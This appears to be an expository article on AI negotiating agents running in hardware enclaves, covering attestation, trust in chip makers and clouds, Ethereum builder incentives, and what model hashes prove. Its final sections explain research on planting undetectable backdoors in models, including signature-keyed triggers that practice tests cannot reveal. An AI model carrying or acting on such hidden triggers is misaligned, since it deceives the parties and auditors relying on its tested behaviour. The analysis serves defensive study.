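Stephenson and colleagues relax these strong assumptions by letting the buyer's agent make random errors in what it pays. The budget limits overpayment, and the seller's agent rejects any underpayment, however small, which ends the deal. If the most valuable possible invention is worth 1 and the seller's share is 60%, the buyer still profits on average with errors of up to 0.6 in either direction, compared with 0.4 without a budget limit. They conclude that the arrangement preserves most of the gains from trade. This is hard to reconcile with their model, in which half of all deals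 fail because errors are equally likely in both directions. A seller's agent that accepted any offer above the mill's $400,000 fallback would save many of these deals, but it would also encourage low offers.

They also consider theft by the companies that provide the enclaves. They propose dividing the secret among five providers so that rebuilding it takes at least three of them. They assume a 4.4% chance of catching the three, and a penalty of $7.5 billion, roughly what each provider's enclave business might be worth. Under these assumptions, which they admit are somewhat ad hoc, stealing a secret worth less than about $1 billion is unprofitable. However, the agents need the whole secret to judge it, and if one enclave puts the pieces together, that enclave's provider could steal it alone. To prevent this, the five enclaves would have to compute jointly on their separate pieces, which is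 much slower.

The mill could avoid showing the method by using a zero-knowledge proof, which establishes one fact about a secret and reveals nothing else. Stephenson and colleagues object that buyers may not know which facts to ask for. Someone who wants a forklift might accept proof that the product lifts 10,000 pounds on very little fuel, but an elephant could also fit that description. Even a proof that something can be done may be valuable to a competitor.

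### What forgetting requires of the enclave

Deletion only works if no copy exists outside the enclave. The language model that reads the method must therefore run inside the enclave too. If the bakery's agent sends the method to a model on an ordinary server, any copy in the server's logs will survive the deletion. The mill should also check that the measured program never writes the method to a disk or sends it over the network.

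The operator must also be unable to restore an earlier state. If it saves the enclave's encrypted memory before the deletion and restarts from the copy, it still can't read the method, but it can let the bakery's agent examine the method and bargain again, as many times as the operator likes. Schlegel and Sun point to one-time programs, which run once and then destroy their secrets, and in practice need trusted hardware. A program that keeps its keys only in memory is safe against a restart from disk, but not against someone who physically restores old memory, an attack that Intel's design does not cover.

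Finally, the enclave's outputs must not reveal the secret, and even "no deal" can leak information. If the bakery can instruct its agent freely, it can tell the agent to exit whenever the method involves a certain enzyme. Twenty sessions that each answer one such yes-or-no question could distinguish about a million possibilities, and the time an agent takes to refuse could reveal more. The mill therefore has to restrict the number of sessions, the possible outputs and the timing of responses, as well as check that the program deletes its data.

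### Whether language models use the protection

Bottazzi and Park (2026), in *Security awareness in LLM agents*, tested how ten language models behave in such a negotiation. Each model played a seller's agent answering a buyer's question about an invention. A second model scored the answers from 0 (nothing disclosed) to 1 (everything disclosed), over 2,000 runs in all.

| What the seller's agent learned | Average disclosure |
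|---|---|
| It is not in an enclave | 0.30 |
| It is in an enclave | 0.45 |
| It is in an enclave, and attestation succeeded | 0.47 |
| It is in an enclave, but attestation failed | 0.09 |

All ten models disclosed less after a failed attestation. The effect of a successful one varied by model. Claude Sonnet 4.6's disclosure rose from 0.24 to 0.64, but GPT-4o disclosed 71% less than when it had only the unverified claim. In an earlier trial with the board game Diplomacy, models formed fewer and weaker alliances when their negotiations were protected, although Bottazzi and Park had expected more alliances.

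The experiment used no real enclave, and the attestation tool only returned "true" or "false", so it measured how models react to a report about security. Low disclosure may also reflect a bargaining tactic more than distrust, and newer models may react differently. In a real system, ordinary code could check the quote before the secret enters the enclave, so the language model would not have to judge the evidence. The model would still have to act on the result, and GPT-4o's behaviour suggests that owners should test how their model does this before they rely on it.

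An agent that forgets is also harder to program well. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) notes that finding the best strategy for such an agent is NP-hard, so no known method is fast on every large case. On the paper's 61 test problems, a leading commercial solver failed on all but tiny ones. Other algorithms quickly found strategies that no small adjustment would improve, though better ones might exist.

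Working software for private bargaining is at the demonstration stage. EigenCloud's *Five AI Agents That Can Prove They're Honest* (2026) describes Molt Negotiation, which won the company's $10,000 contest in February 2026. Each agent keeps its strategy inside an enclave and exchanges only signed offers with the other. When they agree, a program on a blockchain releases the payment. EigenCloud, which provides the enclaves, calls the system a proof of concept. It is some evidence that the parts can work together, but it doesn't show how well they would withstand attacks if the enclaves held a valuable secret.

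### Mediators who profit from what they see

Somebody has to run the protocol in all these designs, and the theory usually treats that party as neutral. Sun, Stephenson and colleagues (2023) criticise cooperative AI research for relying on this assumption in *Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices*. Much of the research assumes that agents can commit to a program or a contract, or can see each other's true parameters. Researchers rarely ask who enforces the commitment and what that party could gain by cheating.

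Sun and colleagues give several examples of manipulation. In an auction where the winner pays the second-highest bid, an auctioneer who sees all the bids can raise the price by inserting a fake bid just below the highest. A mediator who vouches for agents' parameters can take a bribe to misreport them, and no single agent would have proof. Even when the mediator is honest, agents can give it false information or block their rivals' messages.

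They propose studying these failures and testing AI agents on blockchains, where commitment devices already handle large sums. This is a research agenda supported by examples, and it doesn't measure how often AI agents would cheat. Sun also co-wrote the papers on conditional recall and NDAI agreements, and worked at Flashbots, which develops enclave systems for the Ethereum blockchain. Much of the case for the remedy therefore comes from people who are building it.

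### What an Ethereum builder could gain

Ethereum is a public ledger that many computers maintain together. One computer at a time, called the proposer, adds the next block of transactions. Proposers usually take a finished block from whichever specialised builder bids the most. Builders get much of what they put in a block from searchers, automated traders that look for opportunities such as a price gap between two exchanges. A searcher sends a builder its trades and a bid, and the builder collects the bid if the trades go through.

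The builder can read the trades before it assembles the block. Suppose a searcher finds an opportunity worth $1,000 and bids $600. An honest builder includes the trades and collects $600, but a dishonest one can leave them out and make the same trades itself, earning $740 if it can capture 74% of the value. The searcher pays nothing and sees only that its trades failed, which also happens when a rival outbids it.

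nuconstruct's *Builders' Defection and Incentive Compatibility*, published in 2026, estimates that builders outside enclaves could have gained about $26 million in a year this way. The calculation adds up, over all trades,

max(γv − b, 0),

where v is the value of the opportunity, b is the bid and γ is the fraction of the value that a copying builder could capture. The data cover 2.2 million transactions from September 2024 to August 2025, with bids totalling $101.3 million.

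Nobody can observe γ directly, so a companion study, *Imperfect Commitment in Maximal Extractable Value Auctions*, infers it from the bids. In its model, a searcher with an opportunity of very high value v bids γv, just enough to make copying pointless. The bid as a fraction of v should then rise with v and level off at γ.

| Type of trade | Estimated γ | Bids paid | Possible extra gain from copying |
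|---|---|---|---|
| Arbitrage (exploiting a price gap) | 0.74 | $18.3M | $24.3M |
| Liquidation (closing a loan whose collateral has lost value) | 0.88 | $7.0M | $12.4M |
| Sandwich (trading just before and after a victim) | 0.95 | $57.8M | $7.3M |
| Backrun (trading just after someone moves the price) | 0.70 | $18.3M | $5.5M |

The total is about $49 million. nuconstruct assigns $23 million of this to BuilderNet, a network that it treats as running in enclaves, and $26 million to the other builders. The $26 million includes about $10 million for beaverbuild, a large builder that moved its business to BuilderNet during the period. Excluding beaverbuild, the other builders' total is about $16 million.

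These sums measure the incentive to copy, and nuconstruct reports no actual copying. The estimate depends heavily on γ, and bids could level off for other reasons, such as the strength of competition between searchers. The figure for liquidations is especially doubtful. According to the companion study, liquidations should be hard to copy because they need proprietary infrastructure, yet its small sample yields a γ of 0.88.

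nuconstruct goes further and argues that reputation can't keep builders honest. A builder stays honest if

Δ ≤ p × δ/(1 − δ) × π,

where Δ is the gain from copying in one period, p the chance of being caught and losing all future business, π the honest revenue per period, and δ the present value of a dollar earned one period later. For Titan, another large builder, nuconstruct finds that with p at 1%, a dollar earned next year would have to be worth at least 97 cents today. Few firms are that patient. But the calculation compares a year's gains from copying with one month's revenue, as if Titan could take all the gains at once and risk being caught only once. If the gains are spread evenly over twelve months, the threshold drops to about 70 cents, which an ordinary firm would meet. Reputation may therefore work better than nuconstruct concludes, although the temptation is still there.

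### BuilderNet in and out of enclaves

BuilderNet is the largest attempt to remove the temptation with hardware. Flashbots' *Introducing BuilderNet* announced it in November 2024, with Flashbots, beaverbuild and Nethermind as the first operators. In *Questions about BuilderNet Block‑Building, Refund Rule, and TEE Guarantees*, a thread on the project's forum, the user 82y31 asked how a sender could know that its orders reached an enclave. The team replied that senders can check each machine's measurement against the published software and then encrypt their orders with the enclave's key.

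Searchers can also run their own programs in enclaves. *Searching in TDX* describes a minimal virtual machine that runs on somebody else's hardware but that only the searcher can log in to. Once attestation succeeds, the searcher installs its strategy, which the hardware's operator can't read. In another design from Flashbots, the verifier is a contract, a program on the blockchain. A builder's enclave submits its quote to the contract, which checks the quote and registers the enclave's key. By May 2025, Flashbots also had an enclave-based builder working on Unichain, a separate network connected to Ethereum.

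nuconstruct sees evidence in the bids that searchers valued BuilderNet's protection. They paid it only 12.3% of the value of their trades, the lowest share for any major builder, while sending it opportunities that would have been very profitable to copy. Its explanation is that searchers had no need to bid extra to deter copying. This is plausible, but the two observations are not independent, because low bids automatically increase the calculated gain from copying. BuilderNet may also have attracted different searchers and trades.

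The protection has not been continuous. Flashbots admitted only approved operators in approved clouds, and relied on this restriction when researchers published physical attacks on the hardware. More recently, BuilderNet said in an undated notice that its builder nodes are not running in enclaves during a change of security model, although its backrunning and routing services still are. BuilderNet is still a major builder. According to Coin Metrics' *Transaction Priority & Block Building on Ethereum* (2026), only BuilderNet and Titan had delivered more than 500 ether (Ethereum's currency) to proposers in a single day that year. Until the change is complete, searchers have to trust the operators of BuilderNet's builder nodes with any trades those nodes can read. The $16 million figure depends on enclaves protecting those trades. Without that protection, builders between them could take up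 to the full $49 million.

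## The view that attestation only moves trust

While BuilderNet's builders ran in enclaves, searchers did not have to trust the builders' operators. Critics of attestation reply that the searchers still had to trust somebody. *Using TEEs without trusting them* (Zhang, 2024) gave blockchain researchers a "mental model" of an attested enclave as a trusted third party. On this view, the bakery that accepts B's quote stops relying on the mill and relies instead on Intel or AMD, their firmware, their key records and whoever guards the building where the mill's server stands.

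Chip makers describe their products more ambitiously. In a white paper on TDX, Intel writes that customers can exclude the cloud's firmware, software, devices and operators from the trusted computing base, the set of components whose failure would break the protection. The critics mostly accept this claim for firmware and software but reject it for operators, because the operator usually has physical access to the machine.

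### What a verifier has to accept

A verifier that accepts a TDX quote, or an attestation report from AMD's SEV-SNP, relies on each of the following.

| Stage | Intel TDX | AMD SEV-SNP |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacture | Intel gives each processor its secrets and leaks no copy | AMD does the same |
| Certification | Intel's registration service admits only genuine processors | AMD's key service certifies only keys of genuine processors |
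| Signing | Intel's TDX module and two Intel enclaves measure and sign correctly | Firmware on AMD's security processor measures and signs correctly |
| Root key | Intel keeps it safe | AMD keeps it safe |
| Revocation | Intel hears of stolen keys, and the verifier has a recent list | AMD does likewise, and the verifier refuses outdated firmware |
| Custody | Somebody keeps attackers away from the machine | The same |

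The manufacturer appears in nearly every row. Sharemind's *Intel SGX® Remote Attestation*, the documentation of a product for computing on confidential data, is unusually explicit about this dependence. The product's user trusts Intel to store its copy of each processor's provisioning key securely, and to release only enclaves that don't misuse the signing keys derived from that key. TDX builds on the same SGX mechanisms.

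AMD's certificate chain is shorter. According to *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), AMD keeps its root key in tamper-resistant hardware and uses it only to sign an intermediate key for each processor family. The intermediate key signs a certificate for each combination of chip and firmware version. This lets a verifier reject a chip with unpatched firmware, as long as the chip's own secret is safe. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes how to extract that secret from one generation of AMD processors using only software.

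Revocation depends on both the manufacturer and the verifier. Intel's revocation lists and other checking data expire 30 days after download, according to Intel's *Infrastructure Setup*, so a verifier that follows the rules can keep accepting a stolen key for up to a month after Intel revokes it. In November 2025, Intel updated its lists because the researchers behind TEE.fail, a physical attack on the hardware, had built a bot that produced fake quotes with a genuine Intel key. Intel asked verifiers to refresh their lists and warned that the checking tool supplied with the bot would still pass the fakes because it used an old list. Intel could act because the researchers had published their work. It might never notice a thief who forged one quote a year for a valuable negotiation.

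### Who holds the machine

*Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a 2026 essay by an engineer at the blockchain company Ritual, argues that discussions of enclaves conflate three things. Confidential execution means the processor encrypts and isolates the program's memory. Measurement means the processor signs a record of what it loaded. Custody concerns who physically controls the machine and whether they protect it from tampering. Intel and AMD supply confidential execution and measurement, but a standard attestation quote contains no evidence about custody.

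This gap matters because the manufacturers' security claims depend on who has physical control of the machine. *Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025) points out that Intel and AMD do not claim to defend against active tampering, such as inserting a device between the processor and its memory. A customer therefore needs the machine to be somewhere such tampering can't happen, but can't check that it is. *Narrowing the Gap between TEEs Threat Model and Deployment Strategies* (2025) had already proposed adding evidence of the machine's location to attestation. A few months later, TEE.fail and a related attack extracted Intel signing keys with less than $1,000 of equipment.

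The large cloud providers guard their buildings well. Google's data centres have armed guards, biometric checks and six layers of physical access control. But providers differ in which signed statements they will make about a particular machine.

| Service | Signed evidence that the provider has the machine | What a customer still can't check |
|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud confidential virtual machines | None | Where the machine is, and how Google built its firmware |
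| Azure confidential virtual machines | Microsoft certifies a key held by the virtual machine's security module | Whether Microsoft's published source code matches the layer it runs beneath the customer's system |
| AWS Nitro Enclaves | Amazon signs the whole attestation | What Amazon itself does |

Google publishes its firmware as a finished binary and signs the measurement. Anyone with a TDX server in a basement could download that file, boot it and obtain a quote that looks just like one from Google Cloud. Google's separate Confidential Space service issues a token signed by Google, but it runs only containers, which are packaged applications, and not whole virtual machines. Google was reportedly working on a way to tie quotes to its own machines, which according to the essay might arrive by mid-2026.

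With Azure, the customer gets Microsoft's assurance about custody but loses some of the value of the hardware quote. The launch measurement covers a layer of Microsoft software between the processor and the customer's system, and that layer reports what the customer's system loaded. Nitro is the simplest to check because it relies on one signature from one company.

The mill can show the bakery who owns the machine B runs on if it rents from Azure or Amazon, but not if it rents an ordinary confidential virtual machine from Google, even though Google's machines may be just as well guarded.

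One reader of the essay asked whether its message was that enclaves don't work and everyone should just trust Google, Microsoft and Amazon. The author replied that the clouds' contribution is to keep the machines out of an attacker's hands. Supporters of attestation can go further and argue that it matters who receives the trust. The mill profits directly from learning the bakery's price limit, while Google has little use for it. Rezabek and colleagues treat the data centre as a disinterested third party, assuming that a provider would lose more in reputation and business by tampering with its own servers than it could gain. That assumption seems right for flour prices, but it is less convincing when the secret is worth billions or when the cloud provider competes with its customer.

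### What a government can demand

Reputation also gives little protection against a legal order that the provider must keep secret. The Ritual engineer cites the national security letter, a US government demand for records that can forbid the recipient from revealing it. The government issued more than 11,000 of them in 2023. US law limits these letters to certain kinds of records, such as subscriber and billing details, so an order to hand over signing keys or alter a cloud's software would presumably need another legal basis. The worry applies whatever the type of order, because a cloud provider controls the hypervisor, the network and the supply of firmware updates, and a government that can compel the provider can use all of them.

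The essay also claims, in what its author calls speculation, that Intel and AMD almost certainly keep the root keys of every processor they ship. If so, a government that compelled both the chip maker and the cloud provider would have the encrypted data and the keys.

Published documents support part of this. Intel burns two root secrets into an SGX processor. Intel says it deletes every trace of the root seal key, from which enclaves derive keys for the data they store. According to Sharemind's documentation, Intel does know the other secret, the provisioning key, which supports attestation. For servers with several processors, Intel's registration service stores the provisioning root keys if the owner registers the server directly. If the owner registers indirectly, Intel discards the keys as soon as it has derived the key it needs to certify. A field called CachedKeys in each server's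 certificate records whether Intel stored the keys. A bakery could therefore refuse any server whose keys Intel has stored, but it would still have to trust Intel's word that it discarded the keys for the other servers.

Whether AMD could recreate the key that signs a report depends on which key is used. Cloud providers can replace the chip's own key with one that identifies the provider, as *SNPGuard* (2024) describes. Paradžik, Derek and Horvat (2024), in *Formal Security Analysis of the AMD SEV-SNP Software Interface*, explain that the replacement key derives from a seed that AMD maintains, so AMD should be able to recompute it. AMD may also keep the secrets behind the chips' own keys, but this is an inference. Those keys change with the firmware version, and AMD certifies them for firmware released long after it sold the chip, which would be easiest if it had kept the secrets.

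The dispute over stored keys hardly matters for forging quotes, because Intel and AMD own the root signing keys. Either could generate a new key pair, certify it as belonging to a genuine processor, and sign any measurement with it. A government that compelled both the chip maker and the cloud provider could set up an impostor with B's measurement and route the bakery's messages to it. Stored processor secrets would matter more to someone who wanted to read an enclave that is already running, but the keys Intel acknowledges storing are for certifying signatures, not for encrypting the enclave's memory.

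Dionna Glaze, who worked on confidential computing at Google, defends the technology on narrower grounds. In a statement quoted in the essay, Glaze rejects the aim of removing the host from the trust boundary, because no security layer has ever been unbreakable. The technology is instead useful because it makes compelled disclosure too difficult technically, and a cloud provider has a strong business reason not to rob its customers, since one whistleblower could destroy the company. This modest claim is probably correct, but it is less reassuring for a mill in a country whose companies the provider's government regards as targets.

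### Why more operators help correctness and hurt secrecy

One response is to avoid depending on any single operator. Whether this works depends on what the agents need. Suppose n operators in different countries each run the same pricing program on the same inputs, and each is compromised, independently of the others, with probability p. A wrong price goes unnoticed only if all of them are compromised, because a single honest operator would produce a different result. But the inputs leak if even one is compromised:

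P(undetected wrong result) ≤ pⁿ

P(leak) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 5%, going from one operator to five cuts the chance of an undetected wrong price from 5% to less than one in three million, but raises the chance of a leak from 5% to about 23%.

Splitting the secret, as Stephenson and colleagues proposed, reverses the effect on secrecy. If any three of the five operators can reconstruct the inputs but two learn nothing, the chance of a leak falls to about 0.12%. However, the operators must then compute jointly on the separate pieces, a slow process known as multi-party computation. It is even slower when the operators are far apart, as they need to be to escape any one government's control.

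These figures assume that the operators fail independently. Five operators in five countries who all use Intel processors rely on the same root key. If there is a 1% chance that someone can forge Intel certificates, a safe estimate of the chance of an undetected wrong price is at least 1%, however many operators join.

Zhang's survey of past attacks supports the same conclusion. Every enclave vulnerability it covers broke confidentiality, while only some also broke integrity, for example by leaking attestation keys. Zhang therefore recommends designs that rely less on the hardware. Some assume outsiders can see everything inside an enclave and rely on it only for correct results. Another, ZIPNet, is an anonymous messaging system that uses enclaves only to stop participants from flooding it with junk. If an attacker breaks the enclaves, the messages may be corrupted, which is easy to detect,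 but the senders stay anonymous. When an enclave protects something with a market price, such as the keys to a customer's funds, Zhang would make the operator pay into an insurance fund that compensates customers for a leak. None of these measures would protect the bakery's price limit, because a leak would be hard to detect and the loss even harder to value.

### Two agents that distrust the same chip maker

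Suppose the bakery and the mill are in rival countries, and the mill suspects that Intel would help the bakery's government. An Intel quote from A would give the mill no assurance, because Intel could have certified an impostor. The bakery may likewise distrust a chipmaker that the mill prefers.

The mill and the bakery can still deal if each agent runs on a processor whose maker the *other* side trusts. The mill's preferred maker vouches for the bakery's agent, A, and the bakery's preferred maker vouches for the mill's agent, B. Each firm's agent then runs on hardware the firm distrusts, but the machine is in the firm's own building and on its own network, so a hostile maker would have some trouble getting secrets out. To compute a joint result such as the price, the firms can run the agreed program on both makers' chips and accept the price only if the two results match. A flaw in either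 maker's chips could then expose the inputs.

Quotes from several makers help only when each quote covers the whole computation. An agent on an Nvidia GPU needs two quotes from different makers, but each covers a different part of the agent, so a failure at either maker is enough to undermine the attestation.

Rival firms in one country could set up such an exchange today, with one agent running on Intel hardware and the other on AMD. Rival states would find it harder because all five product families compared earlier come from American companies. The British company Arm has designed a counterpart to TDX, but as of 2025, Rezabek and colleagues knew of no commodity hardware that supported it.

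### Getting someone to vouch for the machine

Most practical replies still rely on somebody to vouch for custody, but are meant to widen the choice of who does it. *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, draft dated July 2026) sets out Intel's proposal. Every Intel server that supports attestation has an identifier that appears in its attestation evidence. The Platform Ownership Endorsement is a short file that links this identifier to a named owner, such as a cloud provider. The owner or its delegate signs the file, rather than Intel. The bakery checks B's quote as before, then looks up the endorsement for the server's identifier to learn who owns the server.

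Any hosting company could issue such files, so the bakery would no longer have to choose among three American clouds. A forger with a key from a server in a garage would fail the check, because no respectable company would have endorsed that server. But the file establishes only who owns the server and doesn't cover locks or guards. Bronk and colleagues let each verifier decide which signers to believe. They define no way to withdraw an individual endorsement before it expires, and Intel's software sets the expiry at five years by default. If a cloud provider sells an old server, the endorsement stays valid unless somebody does a factory reset, which gives the machine a new identifier.

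The scheme is not yet ready for general use. Benny_Intel announced the first version of the endorsement software in *Platform Ownership Endorsements*, but so far it only extracts the identifiers. The Ritual engineer had found no mid-sized hosting company that offered an endorsement of any kind, and no announced equivalent for AMD. The closest is AMD's provider-specific key, which AMD's *Versioned Loaded Endorsement Key (VLEK) Certificate Definition* (2023) ties to a named cloud provider, but the name does not establish where the chip is.

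Data centre execution assurance, the design by Rezabek and colleagues, is meant to work even when the customer's host software is hostile. It uses a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security component that records what a server booted and signs the record.

1. The cloud provider certifies the TPMs in its own data centres.
2. The bakery sends a challenge, and B's enclave obtains both a TDX quote and a TPM statement that include it.
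3. The bakery, or code inside the enclave, compares the boot measurements that appear in both.
4. If the mill rents a whole server and controls its host software, a further check applies. The key that signs the TPM statement works only if the server booted the expected software, and the TDX quote contains a hash of that key.

Without the comparison, the mill could pair a genuine quote from a machine in its own garage with a genuine TPM statement from a rented cloud server. Rezabek and colleagues proved the design secure in a version of Martinico and Kohlweiss's model and built a prototype on Google Cloud. The proof assumes that the provider certifies honestly and doesn't tamper with its hardware. When the provider also runs the host software, the link between the two statements depends on the provider's good conduct. The design excludes AMD's processors for now because they record measurements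 only at launch, which leaves too little to compare.

Proof of Cloud is also the name of an alliance that keeps its own register of machines. Human witnesses confirm that a particular provider controls a particular processor, so the provider doesn't have to sign anything. The alliance planned three levels, but only this one was operating when the Ritual engineer reviewed it in 2026. The next would adopt the TPM method, and the last would monitor machines continuously. The register had no public interface for queries, and sending people to inspect every processor will not scale to a large cloud.

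For now, blockchain networks have mostly gone back to choosing their operators. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* finds that all the networks that responded publicly to the 2025 attacks either already restricted who could run a machine or began to do so. Secret Network admits machines on Azure without manual approval because Microsoft vouches for them with its signature, while other machines need a place on an approved list or a vote. This is fairly good evidence for the sceptics' description of attestation, because people with money at stake did not think a valid quote was enough.

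Open hardware is the only reply that tries to do without an endorser. The Trustless TEE Initiative wants chips whose designs anyone can read and whose finished silicon anyone can inspect without destroying it. Its signing chip would regenerate its key each time from tiny manufacturing variations instead of storing it, and an attacker's probe would tend to disturb those variations. The signing chip alone is a four-year programme, and the full processor still needs a feasibility study. Flashbots' *Explore alternative TEE designs* says that a fully open enclave will take time, and proposes trying out academic designs in the meantime. Even with a finished open chip, the bakery would have to trust whoever inspected the one in the mill's server.

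### The signatures under the chain

All these chains also depend on signature schemes that a large quantum computer could break. Intel uses ECDSA, an elliptic-curve scheme, to attest all its TDX products and to sign its new ownership endorsements. Paradžik and colleagues report that AMD signs its reports with ECDSA and the certificates above them with 4096-bit RSA. Someone who could compute Intel's or AMD's private root key from the public key could certify fake processors without access to a real one, and revoking individual chips would not stop them.

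US officials are urging organisations to move to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to resist quantum computers. The advice applies to attestation too, because it uses ECDSA and RSA signatures, which post-quantum signatures would replace. Intel (2026) claims to be the first processor maker with "Post-Quantum Ready Cryptography" in its platforms, but this does not establish that its attestation quotes carry post-quantum signatures.

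Future quantum computers also threaten today's secrets but not today's quotes. A forged quote has to arrive while the agents are negotiating, so a quantum computer built in ten years can't undermine a check the bakery makes today. But someone who records today's key exchange could use that computer to compute gᵃᵇ from gᵃ and gᵇ and read the bakery's price limit. The two firms can prevent this by programming their agents to use a post-quantum key exchange, but they have to wait for the chip makers to provide post-quantum quotes.

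## The view that a model's hash says little about its behaviour

Suppose Intel's keys are safe, a respectable company guards the server, and B's quote is genuine and includes a hash of the exact model B runs. Some critics think the quote still barely helps the bakery tell whether B will offer a fair price.

An attestation quote doesn't establish that a program does what its users want. With ordinary code, a reader can check much of this by studying the source. But a trained model's behaviour depends on its weights, which nobody wrote by hand and nobody can yet read like code.

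### What a matching hash establishes

If two models' weights have the same hash, the weights are identical, byte for byte. How useful this is depends on what the verifier already knows about the copy it is comparing against.

The bakery learns very little from the hash alone. It can tell that the mill has not swapped the model since their last deal, so its past experience of B is still somewhat useful. With a new counterpart, the bakery has no such experience, so the hash only identifies the model.

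If the mill hands over a copy of the weights, or the model is public, the bakery can stage practice negotiations and look for cheating. A model that cheats in a fraction r of negotiations gets through n of them without cheating with probability

(1 − r)ⁿ ≈ e^(−rn),

which is about 5% when rn = 3. So after 3,000 clean negotiations, the bakery can be 95% confident that the model cheats less than once in a thousand. The hash carries this result over from the bakery's copy to the one in B's enclave. But the calculation assumes that real negotiations resemble the practice ones, and that the model does not respond to some difference between them.

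If the mill wants to keep its weights secret, an auditor can test the model and vouch for its hash. The bakery then relies on the auditor as well as the same two assumptions.

Even an honest tester's results apply only to the conditions in which they ran the model. Several things can change an agent's behaviour without changing the hash of its weights.

| What can change | Effect | How a quote could cover it |
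|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Sets the model's role, aims and limits | The scaffold records a hash of the prompt |
| Sampling | The software picks each next word at random from the likely candidates | The measured code fixes the settings, and both sides contribute to the random seed |
| Memory | Notes from earlier sessions enter the prompt | Each session starts empty, or the scaffold records a hash of the notes |
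| Fine-tuned add-on | A small extra file of weights modifies the model as it runs | The scaffold hashes every weight file it loads |

The same model can get substantially different scores on the same test. In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) ran one compressed version of Meta's Llama 3.1 model on three computer set-ups and gave it 500 questions from a general-knowledge test. It scored 48.6%, 51.4% and 52.6%, and they attribute the differences to random sampling. The uncompressed model scored 58.9% when given only the questions, compared with a published score of 66.7%. They attribute this difference to prompting, because the published test included five worked examples in each prompt.

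The mill can let B's quote cover everything in the table, but it may not want to, since the prompt might contain the mill's lowest acceptable price. Even a complete set of hashes only identifies the agent, so somebody still has to find out how that agent behaves.

### What no checker can decide

Two results in theoretical computer science limit what anyone can find out about a program's behaviour. The older is Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. It concerns properties of what programs do, rather than how their code is written. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no algorithm can decide correctly, for every program, whether it has that property.

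No algorithm can tell, for every agent, whether it will ever overcharge. If one could, it could also tell whether any program M ever finishes, by checking an agent that runs M and overcharges only once M finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can determine this for every M.

This is a limited problem for the bakery, because the theorem rules out only a checker that works on every program. It allows proofs about particular programs, which is all that DUPOC needs. The theorem also doesn't strictly apply to a model that reads a prompt of limited length and stops after a fixed number of words, since somebody could in principle try every prompt. But with a vocabulary of 100,000 word fragments, there are 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible prompts of 1,000 fragments. Nobody could try them all, so the bakery needs to know whether some cleverer test could replace the search.

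For some models, none can. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, study a malicious trainer who hides a way to control the model. Consider a classifier that answers +1 or −1. Honest training produces a classifier h. The malicious trainer produces a classifier h̃ and a secret key bk, and can use the key to turn any input x into a very similar input x′ for which

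h̃(x′) = −h̃(x).

The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm can tell h̃ from h. Goldwasser and colleagues prove two versions of undetectability, which differ in what the person checking the model can see.

The backdoor designed to escape detection by someone who can only query the model can be added to any model. The trainer adds a component that checks whether part of the input is a valid digital signature. If it is, the model gives the answer the trainer chose. Otherwise, it gives the original model's answer. Anyone who found an input on which the original and backdoored models differ would have forged a signature. The bakery would therefore learn nothing about the backdoor from a million practice negotiations, provided the signature scheme is secure. Further training doesn't reliably remove the backdoor.

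The stronger version holds even against someone who has all the weights and the training data. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) explains that this standard is stricter because someone with the weights can inspect the model's internals as well as run every test available to someone who can only ask questions. The malicious trainer runs the honest training algorithm on honest data and tampers only with the algorithm's random numbers. The proofs cover two simple kinds of network, each with a single layer of random features or hidden units. They assume that two problems are hard to solve, one involving lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) and the other faint patterns hidden in random data.

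Backdoors are a particular problem for agreements that rely on identical programs. Suppose the bakery and the mill both run a negotiating model that the mill trained with a backdoor, and each enclave confirms that the other's hash matches. The mill alone has the key to the backdoor, so it can still control either copy by putting a signature in the digits of a delivery reference.

### How far the theory reaches real models

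Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) report in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* that, in the lattice-based version of the stronger 2022 result, people without the key can efficiently find inputs that fool the model at least as well as those made with the key. This means the key gives the trainer no special power.

Bogdanov and colleagues describe a construction that avoids this flaw and also works for deep networks. The network's first layer must be a fixed random matrix that compresses n input numbers to m, and the later layers must not stretch or shrink differences too much. The trainer plants a secret vector z such that x and x + z give almost the same output for every x, even though the two inputs differ greatly. Someone could use such pairs to make a forbidden input look like a permitted one. Nobody else can efficiently find pairs whose outputs are nearly as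 close, and the trainer's advantage grows roughly as 2^(n/m).

This is a serious problem for anyone who relies on hashes. When m is much smaller than n, honest and malicious training produce almost the same distribution of weights, so even with unlimited computing power one could hardly tell which produced a given model. An honest trainer and a malicious one could end up with the same weights, and so the same hash, and differ only in what they know, which no inspection of the model can reveal.

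Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026), in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, planted backdoors in standard image classifiers that others had trained, by making small changes to the weights and hiding them under random noise. On one common set of images, the triggers worked more than 93% of the time, and accuracy on normal images fell by 1.5 to 8.5 percentage points. Three detection methods did little better than guessing. The proof of undetectability compares the altered model with an honest one with similar noise added. A buyer who knows the original model's hash can still see that the weights have changed. A hash therefore protects well against tampering by middlemen but not against backdoors planted by the original trainer.

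Language models are harder to backdoor this thoroughly. According to *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026), one existing method creates backdoors that nobody can trigger efficiently without the key, even with the weights, but it doesn't fully hide their presence. Another method hides the backdoor's presence but relies on a form of code scrambling that is far too slow to use.

*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) argues that if an attacker can only add bad examples to the training data, a defender with enough labelled examples can reconstruct any backdoor that works. Such an attacker labels examples according to a secret rule, which the model learns in training. A defender with equally many labelled examples can learn the rule by running the same training. If the rule is too hard for the defender to learn, it is also too hard for the model, and the attack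 fails. Experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights fitted this pattern, and none produced a backdoor that both worked and resisted reconstruction.

But the defender needs examples of the trigger, and Kaneko notes that having the weights doesn't supply them. The result also doesn't cover trainers who write to the weights directly. It would help the bakery if an outsider had poisoned the mill's training data, but not if the mill itself were the attacker.

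### Models that behave differently under test

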